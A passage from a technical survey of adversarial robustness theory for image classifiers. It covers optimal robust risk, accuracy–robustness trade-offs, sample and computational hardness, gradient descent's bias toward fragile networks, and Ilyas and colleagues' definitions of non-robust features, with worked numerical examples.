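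With more than two classes, knowing which pairs of images conflict is not enough to determine the best possible robust accuracy. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, give an example with three equally likely images, each from a different class. If every two of their balls overlap but no point lies in all three, a classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels in each overlap is right half the time. If all three balls share a point, no classifier can be right more than a third of the time. Dai and colleagues therefore record which groups of images conflict and use linear programming to find the best classifier.

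### What the formula gives for real images

At the usual budgets, the formula gives a lowest possible risk of zero. Bhagoji and colleagues applied it to 2,000 training images of cats and 2,000 of horses from CIFAR-10. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the lowest possible risk stayed at zero until the budget passed 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. For cats and dogs, Pydi and Jog found that it was still zero at 40/255. For the handwritten digits 3 and 7, the risk was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, where it jumped to one half because an attacker can then turn every pixel of any image the same mid-grey.

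Trained networks do much worse than the best possible classifier. Under ℓ2 attacks, Bhagoji and colleagues found that this gap widened as the attack budget grew, and that adversarial training stopped converging on CIFAR-10 beyond a budget of 1.5. Dai and colleagues found a far larger gap when they used more than two classes.

When Pydi and Jog added Gaussian noise to the images, as engineers sometimes do in training, the lowest possible risk at an ℓ2 budget of 3 rose from zero to at least 0.25. But the standard deviation of this noise was half the average distance between images of the two classes, so the noisy classes overlap a good deal even without an attacker, and the increase reflects the heavy noise more than the photographs themselves.

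The formula can also give zero on a sample when the true value for the distribution is higher, as it is for the Tsipras distribution, where it is 5%. Two inputs from different classes conflict only if they are within 0.12 of each other in every coordinate, but noise alone will make them differ by about 5 in at least one of the 10,000 weak coordinates. A sample of any practical size therefore contains no conflicts, and the formula gives zero. A sample of photographs could miss a real conflict in the same way if the labels depend partly on many weak patterns.

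### When one classifier cannot be best at both

A single classifier may not reach both the lowest standard error and the lowest adversarial risk, even when both values are known. Bhagoji and colleagues studied this for two equally common Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same spread. The best classifier is always linear. If the coordinates are independent with standard deviation 1, then under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε, the best weight on each coordinate is its mean shrunk toward zero by ε, or zero if the mean's absolute value is less than ε.

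Suppose one coordinate has mean 2y and 100 others each have mean 0.3y. The most accurate classifier uses all of them and has a standard error of about 0.02%, but its adversarial risk is 17% at a perturbation budget of 0.3. The most robust classifier uses only the strong coordinate, which lowers the adversarial risk to 4.5% but raises the standard error to 2.3%.

Robustness and accuracy do not conflict if the attacker has an ℓ2 budget and the classes spread equally in all directions, because the same classifier is then best at every budget. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from a mismatch between the attacker's norm and the shape of the data.

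Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, showed that this escape also requires the two classes to be equally common. Otherwise the best boundary moves as the attacker's budget grows. For example, suppose two classes on a line have means 1 and −1 and standard deviation 1, and 90% of inputs belong to the class at 1. The most accurate cut-off is about −1.1. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can push the classes towards each other, and the most robust cut-off is about −2.2, which protects the common class but misclassifies more of the rare one. Moving the cut-off lowers the adversarial risk from 12.2% to 9.9% but raises the standard error from 7.0% to 8.9%. More data or computing power would not remove this difference, because both cut-offs are calculated from the exact distribution.

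### Concentration of measure

Other theorems start from the classifier's mistakes. In many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all the probability lies close to any set whose probability isn't extremely small, a property called concentration of measure. So if a classifier's mistakes aren't extremely rare, most inputs are a short distance from one.

Suppose each input has d independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs. Then at least half of all inputs are within an ℓ2 distance of 2.33 of a misclassified input, and at least 99% are within 4.65, no matter how the mistakes are arranged. These distances don't grow with d, but the length of a typical input grows roughly as √d. With 3,072 coordinates, the typical length is about 55, so an attacker starting from any of half the inputs can reach a misclassified one with a change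 of about 4% of that length. Pydi and Jog cite similar results for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and for strings of random bits.

These theorems use the exact reading of adversarial risk, in which an attack succeeds only if the classifier is wrong about the altered input. A perfect classifier is never wrong, so no attack on it can succeed. Tsipras and colleagues point out that perfect accuracy is enough for perfect robustness in the sphere example, so there is no trade-off between them.

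On the constant reading, a classifier fails on an input if it gives any point within the perturbation radius a label other than the input's true label. If the inputs come from a single Gaussian and each class has half the probability, at least 98% of inputs are within 2.33 of the other class. Even the true labelling function therefore has an adversarial risk of at least 98% at that radius.

The usual reply is that photographs occupy small regions of pixel space rather than spreading through it like this. If the regions of different classes are well apart, a classifier can label every point in them correctly, leaving no mistakes near any photograph. An occasional mistake also does limited harm if the misclassified photograph is far from the others.

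However, all distances shrink inside a tight Gaussian cluster, so a classifier that is wrong on 1% of the cluster is vulnerable to even smaller changes. Small regions therefore protect a classifier only if it can get whole regions right, or if photographs within a class are scattered too widely for many of them to lie near any one mistake.

Concentration can also apply to data that fill almost none of the space. Pydi and Jog cite a result for images generated from a long list of Gaussian numbers. These lists are concentrated, and if small changes to a list make only small changes to the image, the images are concentrated too. But if the generator switches from cats to dogs within a short distance, a small change in the list can make a large change in the image, and the bound on robustness is then weak.

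Two further limits make these theorems less informative about real classifiers. Bhagoji and colleagues note that the bounds are informative only above a critical budget and depend on the classifier's standard error. The transport formula, by contrast, works at any budget and even when a perfect classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues add that a bound that holds for every classifier can't explain why adversarial training makes networks so much more robust.

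### Removing the conflict by redefining adversarial risk

Suggala and colleagues argue that the trade-off comes from a poor definition. If a small change really turns a cat into a dog, a classifier should not be penalised for answering "dog". They therefore introduce a reference classifier, such as human vision. A change counts as adversarial only if it meets these conditions:

- The reference gives the original and the altered input the same label.
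- The classifier under test agrees with the reference on the original input.
- The classifier under test disagrees with the reference on the altered input.

Suppose the reference classifier has the lowest possible standard error. Then the two goals don't conflict, because the reference has both the best possible accuracy and zero adversarial risk, which counts only disagreements with the reference. Suggala and colleagues prove that minimising standard error plus any multiple of this new adversarial risk always yields a classifier with the best possible accuracy. The result also holds for a common training loss, as long as no input has nearly even odds between the two labels.

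On the Tsipras distribution, the most accurate classifier relies almost entirely on the weak coordinates, and the attack flips its output on nearly every input. If this classifier is also the reference, none of those flips count as errors, and its adversarial risk falls from nearly 100% to zero even though it behaves the same under attack.

Whether this verdict is right depends on whose judgment is the reference. A person who notices only x₁ would see no change in the attacked inputs and would call the new outputs mistakes. This person is right only 95% of the time, so the theorem no longer applies if they are the reference. Suggala and colleagues accept that the trade-off returns in this case, because accuracy favours the best prediction while robustness favours agreement with the reference.

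They defend their assumption by arguing that people usually supply the labels, so human vision should be the best classifier for the task. This is reasonable for clear photographs. But Tsipras and colleagues observe that networks beat people on some benchmarks, and suggest that the networks may be using brittle patterns that people ignore. Where that is true, a classifier that matches human judgement under attack must lose some accuracy, and the new definition does not prevent that loss.

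### Too few training examples

In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) keep the usual definition of robustness and attribute the loss of accuracy to too small a training set. They assume that allowed changes to an input never alter the best possible prediction, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists. Adversarial training may still lower standard accuracy, because the robust function is more complicated and takes more examples to learn.

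In one example, the task is to predict a number. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and a few lie slightly to either side of one. The true output is the nearest whole number, so its graph is a staircase with a flat step around each whole number. With 40 examples, standard training fits a straight line, which is right at every whole number and slightly wrong beside it. Adversarial training has to make the curve flat around every training example, so it produces an irregular staircase that is badly wrong at whole numbers missing from the training set. With 25,000 examples, the training set includes every step, and adversarial training gives a lower error than standard training.

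The training loss in this example is convex, so it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. This rules out poor optimisation as the cause of the result, but the complexity of the robust function can explain it. When Raghunathan and colleagues made the true output the same everywhere, the robust function became a simple flat line, and adversarial training helped at every sample size.

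Robustness can also require more data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) builds on a result by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues about two Gaussian classes in d dimensions. The class means have coordinates of typical size 1, and the noise in each coordinate is about d^(1/4). A linear classifier can reach a standard error of 1% from one labelled example, using the example multiplied by its label as its weights. But with fewer than about ε²√d/log d labelled examples, no learning method gets an adversarial risk much below one half.

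The difference comes from noise in the weights. On an unmodified input, the noise contributions largely cancel, and the weighted sum has a typical size of about d. An attacker can shift each coordinate to match the sign of its weight, so the shifts add up and change the sum by about ε·d^(5/4). Averaging n examples divides this change by √n, so robustness requires n to grow roughly as ε²√d.

Zhai and colleagues prove that the extra examples don't need labels. A learner can use a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to d to find the direction in which the data vary most, which is close to the line through the two class means. It then needs a single labelled example to tell which end of the line belongs to which class. The resulting classifier has an adversarial risk of at most 1% for ℓ∞ budgets up to 0.5.

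Raghunathan and colleagues used unlabelled data in the staircase problem too. They had a standard model label 1,000 extra inputs, then trained a robust model on all the data. This removed most of the gap in error between standard and adversarial training.

### Which account fits trained networks?

Adversarial training clearly has a cost in practice. Tsipras and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at several ℓ∞ budgets and attacked each at the budget it was trained for:

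| Training budget | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 92.20% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Mixing unmodified images into the training batches recovered some of the lost standard accuracy. At 8/255, it raised standard accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%.

An adversarially trained network reached 100% standard and robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. Raghunathan and colleagues argue from this that the accuracy lost in robust training can't come from a conflict between the two goals, but the result doesn't rule out a conflict on new inputs. A flexible enough network could also fit a sample from the Tsipras distribution perfectly, since the sample contains no conflicts, and the bound would still apply to its accuracy on new inputs.

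How the loss in accuracy changes with more training data is better evidence of whether robustness and accuracy conflict. If they do, the gap in standard accuracy should level off above zero as the training set grows, but if the gap comes from too little data, it should vanish. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy on small sets of handwritten digits but reduced it on the full set, which looks like a conflict. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered standard error on digits at every training set size they tried, and attributed the disagreement to a better starting point for training. On CIFAR-10, they found that the gap shrank as they added images, and expected it to close with enough data.

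Later results partly support this. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues was 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unmodified images than its counterpart with standard training. The 2024 record network, trained on a huge synthetic dataset, is only 1.1 points below the standard network in the RobustBench table. So a large part of the original loss in accuracy was avoidable.

The rest of the accuracy gap is harder to explain. The record robust network is much larger than the standard network it is compared with and was trained on far more images, yet it is still almost six points behind the best standard accuracy in Bunzel's 2026 comparison. Either a small unavoidable loss of accuracy or a shortage of data would fit these numbers. Distinguishing them would require giving the same large network design both standard and robust training on increasing amounts of the same data, to see whether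 the gap closes.

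## Why does ordinary training miss a robust classifier that exists?

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, the coordinate x₁ equals y, and 40,000 further coordinates each equal 0.01y. The classifier that outputs the sign of x₁ is always right. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 can't change that sign, so this classifier also has zero adversarial risk. But standard training of a linear classifier produces a different rule, which is equally accurate without an attack but fails on every attacked input.

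A linear classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates. For a standard loss, each gradient step adds a positive multiple of the vector yx to the weights. Here yx is the same for both inputs, namely 1 followed by 40,000 entries of 0.01. If training starts with all weights at zero, the weights therefore stay in proportion to this vector. With a weight of 1 on x₁ and 0.01 on each weak coordinate, the score for the correct label is

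$$1 \times 1 + 40{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 5$$

The weak coordinates contribute 4 of the 5. An attacker who moves every coordinate by 0.02 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 0.02 times the sum of the weights:

$$0.02 \times (1 + 40{,}000 \times 0.01) = 8.02$$

The score falls to −3.02, so the output is wrong. If the attacker instead randomly moves each coordinate up or down by 0.02, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by only about 0.045.

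In the earlier two-coordinate example, the weak coordinate did harm only when it had a very large weight. Here no single weight is large, but the weak coordinates are numerous enough to have the same effect together. With fewer than 9,800 of them, the same training would give a robust classifier.

The trained rule is also the maximum-margin rule, the one whose linear boundary lies furthest from the inputs in the ℓ2 norm. Its distance from them is √5, or about 2.24, compared with 1 for the sign of x₁, so the trained rule is the more robust of the two against ℓ2 attacks. It fails against ℓ∞ attacks because a budget of 0.02 lets the attacker change all 40,001 coordinates at once, which adds up to an ℓ2 length of 4. More generally, Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on a common loss approaches the maximum-margin rule on any data a linear rule can separate.

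Changing the loss changes which classifier gradient descent approaches. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that linear classifiers trained against ℓ∞ attacks approach a robust maximum-margin rule, at a faster rate than an earlier theorem had established. Among rules whose weights have the same ℓ2 length, this one has the largest score after the worst attack. In the example, each unit of weight on a weak coordinate adds 0.01 to the score and lets the attacker subtract 0.02, so the best weight on each weak coordinate is zero and the rule uses only x₁.

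Standard training misses the robust classifier in this example even though it is simple, quick to compute and easy to identify from two training examples. For other tasks, researchers have proved that robust classifiers can be complicated or hard to compute, or can require a lot of data.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to compute

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a task for which robust learning needs few examples but a huge amount of computation. The construction starts with Gaussian noise in d dimensions and a hidden subspace chosen at random. Inside the subspace, the two classes lie well apart, but many of their statistics, such as averages and spreads, match those of the noise. A learner who knows the subspace can classify robustly, but finding it is very hard. A linear classifier can label unmodified inputs using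 one further coordinate that contains the label, but an attacker can erase that information with a small change.

The hardness proof covers statistical-query algorithms, which use averages instead of individual examples. Each query returns the average of some function of the input and label, to within a small tolerance. Gradient descent fits this description because a gradient is an average over examples. Bubeck and colleagues show that any such algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in d to learn a classifier that withstands even tiny changes to the input. This remains true if the answers are exponentially precise.

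The result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, but it covers only this kind of algorithm, which excludes nearest-neighbour classifiers, for example. Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for every efficient algorithm but could not prove it. They point out that efficient algorithms are known to get around an exponential bound of this kind only in problems that involve linear equations over finite number systems, while their task uses real numbers.

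*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) goes further by constructing tasks for which every robust classifier is slow to run. Let g be a function that assigns a random bit to every string of n bits. There are far more such functions than short programs, so for nearly every g, no efficient program predicts g(x) noticeably better than guessing. Each input starts with a bit that gives its class, followed by a random string x and then g(x) for class 0 or the opposite bit for class 1.

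A fragile classifier reads the front bit. If an attacker overwrites that bit, the only way to tell the classes apart is to compute g(x). A classifier with a table of all 2ⁿ values of g can do this, but no efficient classifier can.

As the task stands, the attacker could also flip the bit after x and turn one class into the other, so no classifier would be robust, however slow. Degwekar and colleagues solve this with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some bits have flipped. The simplest code sends each bit three times and takes a majority vote, which corrects any single flip. Better codes correct flips in a fixed fraction of all the bits. They encode x and the bit after it, but leave the front bit unprotected. The slow classifier can then undo the attacker's changes, look up g(x) and compare it with the bit after x. The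 attacker can still easily destroy the clue in the front bit.

This result also needs no unproved assumption, since simple counting shows that hard functions g exist. A variant replaces g with a pseudorandom function, which is quick to compute with a secret key and looks random without it. Some fast classifier is then robust to flips in an eighth of the bits, but no efficient learner can find it from examples. The variant requires that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, exist. The hardness of another of their tasks relies on the assumption that certain noisy messages are hard to decode (Learning Parity with Noise and Learning with Errors). Gourdeau and colleagues give a simpler proof that robust learning can be hard. They assume only that some class of functions is hard to learn even without an attacker, which is slightly weaker than assuming that one-way functions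 exist.

None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic posted a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, whose core algorithm came from one of its Claude models. The statistical-query bound and the random-function task hold however fast anyone can solve 3-SAT. The other results assume that certain problems have no polynomial-time solution. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would disprove those assumptions, but the new algorithms do not run in polynomial time, and whether any algorithm for 3-SAT can is still an open question (P versus NP).

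Image classification seems unlikely to be a task of this kind. Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse, that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, the task can be used to build a one-way function. They would find it very surprising if image classification gave rise to cryptography, and they suggest that for natural tasks we may not have found the right algorithm yet. Their converse uses a demanding definition of "hard to learn", in which one efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner.

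### Robust classifiers that are complicated

A robust classifier may run quickly and still be more complicated than the kind of classifier we train. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which each input coordinate independently equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The simple classifiers are the linear ones, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.5 (an ℓ∞ limit).

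With 40,000 coordinates, the sum of the coordinates is 800y on average, with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is wrong only about 0.003% of the time. But the attacker can shift the sum by 20,000, which flips almost every output. Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because Nakkiran proves that the adversarial risk of every linear classifier stays above a fixed constant, no matter how many coordinates there are. A classifier that uses a single coordinate resists the attack, but it is wrong 49% of the time even without one.

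The robust classifier rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1, then adds the results. Rounding undoes every change smaller than 1, so the error is about 0.003% with or without an attacker. This classifier is only slightly more complicated than the sum, but it isn't linear.

Linear classifiers face a trade-off on these data, because adding up more coordinates makes them both more accurate and easier to attack. Classifiers that can round avoid this trade-off, whereas every classifier faces one in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues. Nakkiran suggests that the trade-off in real networks could likewise come from the networks rather than the images. In a second construction, which uses a hard function much as Degwekar and colleagues do, the robust classifier needs exponential time, while the fragile one uses only one coordinate.

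Some evidence suggests that robustness takes extra capacity in practice. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks were more robust, up to a point. In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) made the task easier instead. They adversarially trained networks to tell one CIFAR-10 class from the rest, and varied how many separate labels the other nine classes had. Robust accuracy fell as the number of labels grew.

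They then replaced a single ten-class network with ten networks that each recognise one class. Under a PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, this raised accuracy from 47.4% to 55.4% for a small design, but only from 61.5% to 63.5% for a larger one. We would expect this pattern if the small network lacked capacity. But ten networks also have ten times as many parameters, so we cannot separate the effects of an easier task and a larger size from this experiment.

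### Robustness can need more examples

A learner with unlimited computing power and the right kind of classifier may still have too few examples. The clearest comparison is the one by Bhattacharjee and colleagues for linearly r-separable data, where some linear classifier has zero adversarial risk at budget r. Their bounds can be restated as the number of examples it takes to bring the standard error or the adversarial risk down to a small value η:

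| Goal | Examples needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Standard error η, with the maximum-margin rule | ρ²/η |
| Adversarial risk η at budget r, with any algorithm, on the hardest such data | at least d/η |
| Adversarial risk η at budget r, when a linear classifier is perfect even at r + γ | Δ²/(γ²η) |

Here Δ is the greatest distance between two inputs, and ρ is Δ divided by the margin. CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072 coordinates, so robustness could take thousands of times as many examples if ρ is small. When the classes have a spare margin γ, doubling γ divides the number of examples needed by four.

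Bubeck and colleagues show that if one of N candidate classifiers is robust, a learner can find one nearly as good with a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of N. Even with 2ᵈ candidates, the learner needs only about d examples. However, it has to compare all the candidates, which can take exponential time.

Sometimes no amount of data is enough to find a robust classifier. Gourdeau and colleagues consider strings whose first two bits are always equal, with a label that is given either by the first bit or by the second. Both rules produce the same training data, so a learner can't tell which bit determines the label. But if an attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree. Any learner therefore has an adversarial risk of at least one half for one of the rules, under the exact definition of that risk, which requires the classifier to give the altered input its own true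 label. Gourdeau and colleagues prove a similar result for every nontrivial class of functions when the learner can't assume anything about the distribution.

In the 40,000-coordinate example, by contrast, more data would make no difference. Two training examples already cover every possible input, and standard training on a million copies of them gives the same fragile rule.

### How gradient descent produces fragile networks

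Gradient descent's bias towards large margins protects linear classifiers against ℓ2 attacks, but it can make neural networks fragile even to these attacks. The main theorems concern two-layer ReLU networks. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the input plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero otherwise. The second layer takes a weighted sum of these outputs, and the sign of this sum is the label.

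Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and separately Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, proved where training such a network leads. They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is low enough, the parameters θ keep growing, but their proportions settle at a stationary point of this problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i$$

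Here Φ is the network's output. At a stationary point, no small change to the parameters gives a first-order improvement, but a better solution may exist elsewhere. The problem is to find the smallest parameters that still give every example a score of at least 1. For a linear classifier, this is the same as keeping the boundary far from the examples, but for a network it may not be.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that the two goals can conflict. For training examples that are nearly at right angles, they constructed a robust network and showed that every stationary point is much more fragile. But the proof requires fewer examples than input coordinates and covers attacks only on the training examples. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both limits by studying data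 that form k clusters.

A simplified case shows the difference between the two kinds of network. The inputs have 10,000 coordinates and fall into 100 clusters, 50 with each label. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another, and each has length 100. Any two centres are therefore about 141 apart, so if we ignore the spread within each cluster, a classifier could at best withstand ℓ2 changes of about 70.

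The robust network has one neuron for each cluster, with a negative constant that keeps the neuron's output at zero for inputs from all other clusters. An attacker must move an input by at least 50 to switch off its cluster's neuron or switch on another.

The fragile network has only one neuron for each label, whose weights are the sum of all the centres with that label. It also classifies every centre correctly. But an attacker can move an input a distance of 1 away from each of the 50 centres with its own label, and a distance of 1 towards each of the other 50. These 100 steps are at right angles to each other, so together they move the input a distance of only 10. This halves the correct neuron's output and raises the wrong neuron's output to the same level, so any further movement in the same direction flips the label.

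In general, the robust network withstands changes on the order of √d, while the fragile one fails at about √(d/k). Frei and colleagues prove that gradient flow leads to networks that classify new inputs accurately but are only about as robust as the fragile one, however many neurons they have. A single change, with its sign reversed for the other label, fools such a network on nearly all inputs, and the same change works against every network that gradient flow could converge to. Researchers see similar effects in real networks, where a single perturbation can fool a network on many images and adversarial examples transfer between networks.

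Training pulls the weights of a neuron that adds to the +1 score towards every +1 example that activates it. The labels do not distinguish between clusters in the same class, so the clusters pull about equally, and the weights end up close to the average of the cluster centres. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved this for ordinary gradient descent after a finite number of steps, starting from very small weights. The theorem requires the number of coordinates, d, to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. This is far from realistic, but the same averaging appeared in the paper's simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 coordinates.

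If averaging is the problem, labelling each cluster separately should help. Li and colleagues prove that training on these finer labels makes each neuron respond to a single cluster, and that the resulting two-class classifier withstands changes on the order of √d. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by merging the ten classes into two groups of five. Under PGD attacks, networks trained on all ten labels distinguished the two groups more reliably than networks trained only on the two group labels.

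Qian and colleagues found that more labels reduced robustness, which seems to contradict this. But they used adversarial training, which already penalises fragile averages, so finer labels may only have made the task harder.

Changing the neurons can also help. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, raise each neuron's output to a power and rescale it, so that the neuron responds strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights. An average of 50 centres is only weakly aligned with each of them, so training should favour neurons that match a single centre. With 100 clusters, the smallest input change that flips the output would then grow from 10 to about 70. Min and Vidal prove that a network with such neurons is robust. Their claim that training finds this network is partly conjecture, though their experiments support it.

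In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) study a case closer to the 40,000-coordinate example. In their data, each class has robust features that appear in few places and non-robust features that appear in many. They prove that a two-layer convolutional network mainly learns the non-robust features under standard training, while adversarial training strengthens the robust features and suppresses the non-robust ones.

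Even when gradient descent is biased toward a robust solution, it can approach that solution very slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two neurons and two training examples, at −1 and 1 on a line. The best boundary is at 0, and gradient descent approaches it, but for almost every starting point the distance to it shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, since they can contain this small network.

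### Which explanations fit image networks?

The bias of gradient descent is the most plausible reason why standard training produces image networks with almost no robustness. Adversarial training also uses gradient descent, but it gives similar network designs much higher robust accuracy. So the designs and the algorithm can both produce considerable robustness, and the main difference is the loss. Yang and colleagues' networks were almost perfectly robust on test images they had trained on, so capacity is not the obstacle for those images.

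A shortage of data doesn't explain the failure of standard training either, because the classifier fails even on images it was trained on. For example, the linear digit classifier of Tsipras and colleagues failed under attack on most of its training images.

The theorems on clusters are weaker evidence about how the bias works in deep networks, because they cover two-layer networks and artificial data. Real image classes are not neat groups of clusters at right angles. Finer labels improve robustness, as feature averaging predicts, but networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 labels still have about zero robust accuracy at 8/255. These networks may still average features within each class, for instance across dog breeds. Li and colleagues conjecture that networks combine many meaningful local features into one fragile feature, but their experiments do not test this in the earlier layers of a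 deep network. Other causes, such as fitting mislabelled images, may add to the fragility.

Data and capacity matter more for the errors that remain after adversarial training. Adversarially trained networks can be perfectly robust on their training images and still fail on more than half of new ones. We would expect a gap this large if robust learning needs more examples. Bartoldson and colleagues narrowed the gap using far more data and a much larger network, so their result supports both explanations but doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

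Computational hardness is the least supported explanation for images. The hard tasks all depend on a hidden subspace or a scrambled function, and nobody has found anything similar in photographs. People also recognise attacked images quickly and with few errors, so at least one efficient robust classifier exists. There may still be no efficient algorithm that can learn one from labelled photographs, but progress since 2017 has shown no sign of a computational barrier.

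## What is a non-robust feature?

In the examples so far, the fragile coordinates were part of the design. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that photographs naturally contain many fragile patterns. They hypothesized that networks are vulnerable because they use features that predict the label well on new images but are easy to flip.

If the non-robust features hypothesis is right, adversarial examples exploit fragile patterns that help a network classify new images, so training for accuracy doesn't discourage the network from using them. People recognise a cat by its ears and tail, but standard training rewards the use of any pattern that predicts "cat", including patterns people can't see. Many researchers had instead treated adversarial examples as a malfunction, caused by chance patterns in the training set or by the odd geometry of high-dimensional spaces. On that view, the network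 reacts to something that doesn't help with new images, and better training should remove the reaction.

The hypothesis would also explain transfer. Networks trained separately on similar photographs are likely to pick up similar features, so a change that flips a feature in one network will often flip it in another. If the hypothesis is right, an explanation of a network's outputs that mentions only things people can see leaves out part of what the network uses.

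The claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to comments on the paper, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) wrote that adversarial examples can come from bugs such as overfitting as well as from the dataset. They claim only that fixing the bugs would not be enough to eliminate them.

### The formal definitions

Let the label y be +1 or −1. As before, a feature f can be any function of the input, such as a measure of how furry an image looks. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale each feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 on the data. Otherwise, multiplying a feature by ten would appear to make it ten times as useful. They then define:

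- **Useful feature:** f is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[y\, f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

- **Robust feature:** a useful feature f is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

- **Useful, non-robust feature:** f is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

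When the classes are equally common, the average in the first definition is the correlation between the feature and the label, which is at most 1. The second definition uses the same average after an attacker has changed every input to make the feature as misleading as possible. We can call this second average the feature's robust usefulness. A non-robust feature has positive usefulness and negative robust usefulness.

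In the two-coordinate data, where x₁ = y and x₂ = 0.01y, both coordinates have a usefulness of 1 once we rescale them to variance 1. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, the robust usefulness of x₁ is 0.98 and that of x₂ is −1. At a budget of 0.005, the attacker can shift the rescaled x₂ by only 0.5, so x₂ is a robust feature too. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the budget and the norm.

Both definitions use averages, which can hide many failures. If a feature takes only the values +1 and −1, and an attacker can make it disagree with the label on 40% of inputs, its robust usefulness is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Because this is positive, the feature counts as robust, although a classifier that used it alone would have an adversarial risk of 40%.

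### Why a standard loss ignores robustness

In this framework a classifier adds up its features with weights w_f, adds a constant b, and outputs the sign of the result. The simplest loss that rewards correct labels is the negative of the average score for the correct label:

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[y\Big(b+\sum_f w_f f(x)\Big)\Big] = -\,b\,\mathbb{E}[y]-\sum_f w_f\,\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$$

When the classes are equally common, the term with b is zero, and the loss depends on each feature only through its usefulness multiplied by its weight. Two features with a usefulness of 0.9 lower this loss equally, even if only one of them is robust. If we fix the ℓ2 length of the weights, the loss is lowest when each weight is proportional to its feature's usefulness.

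Losses used in practice also depend on how features vary together, but they still use only the features' values on unmodified inputs. Robustness depends on the features' values on nearby inputs, which these losses don't include.

An adversarial loss includes those nearby values, so training with it discourages reliance on non-robust features. But the attacker has to choose one change for all the features together, and a change that flips one feature may not flip another. A combination of features can therefore have higher robust usefulness than measuring each feature separately would suggest, and a classifier's robustness depends on the combination it uses.

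### A formula for linear features

For most features, robust usefulness is hard to calculate, because it requires the worst change for every input. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found a simple formula for linear ones. Suppose the inputs have mean zero. A linear feature with weights a is

$$f(x)=\frac{a^\top x}{\|a\|_\Sigma},\qquad \|a\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma\, a}$$

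Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and the denominator is the standard deviation of aᵀx, so f has variance 1.

Because f is linear, f(x + δ) = f(x) + f(δ), and the effect of a change doesn't depend on the input it is added to. The attacker wants yf(δ) to be as low as possible. The sign of y makes no difference to how low it can go, because if δ is an allowed change, so is −δ. The lowest possible value of aᵀδ is −ε times the dual norm of a, written ‖a‖∗. For an ℓ∞ budget this is the sum of the absolute weights, since the attacker moves every coordinate by ε against its weight. For an ℓ2 budget it is the ordinary length of a. Hence

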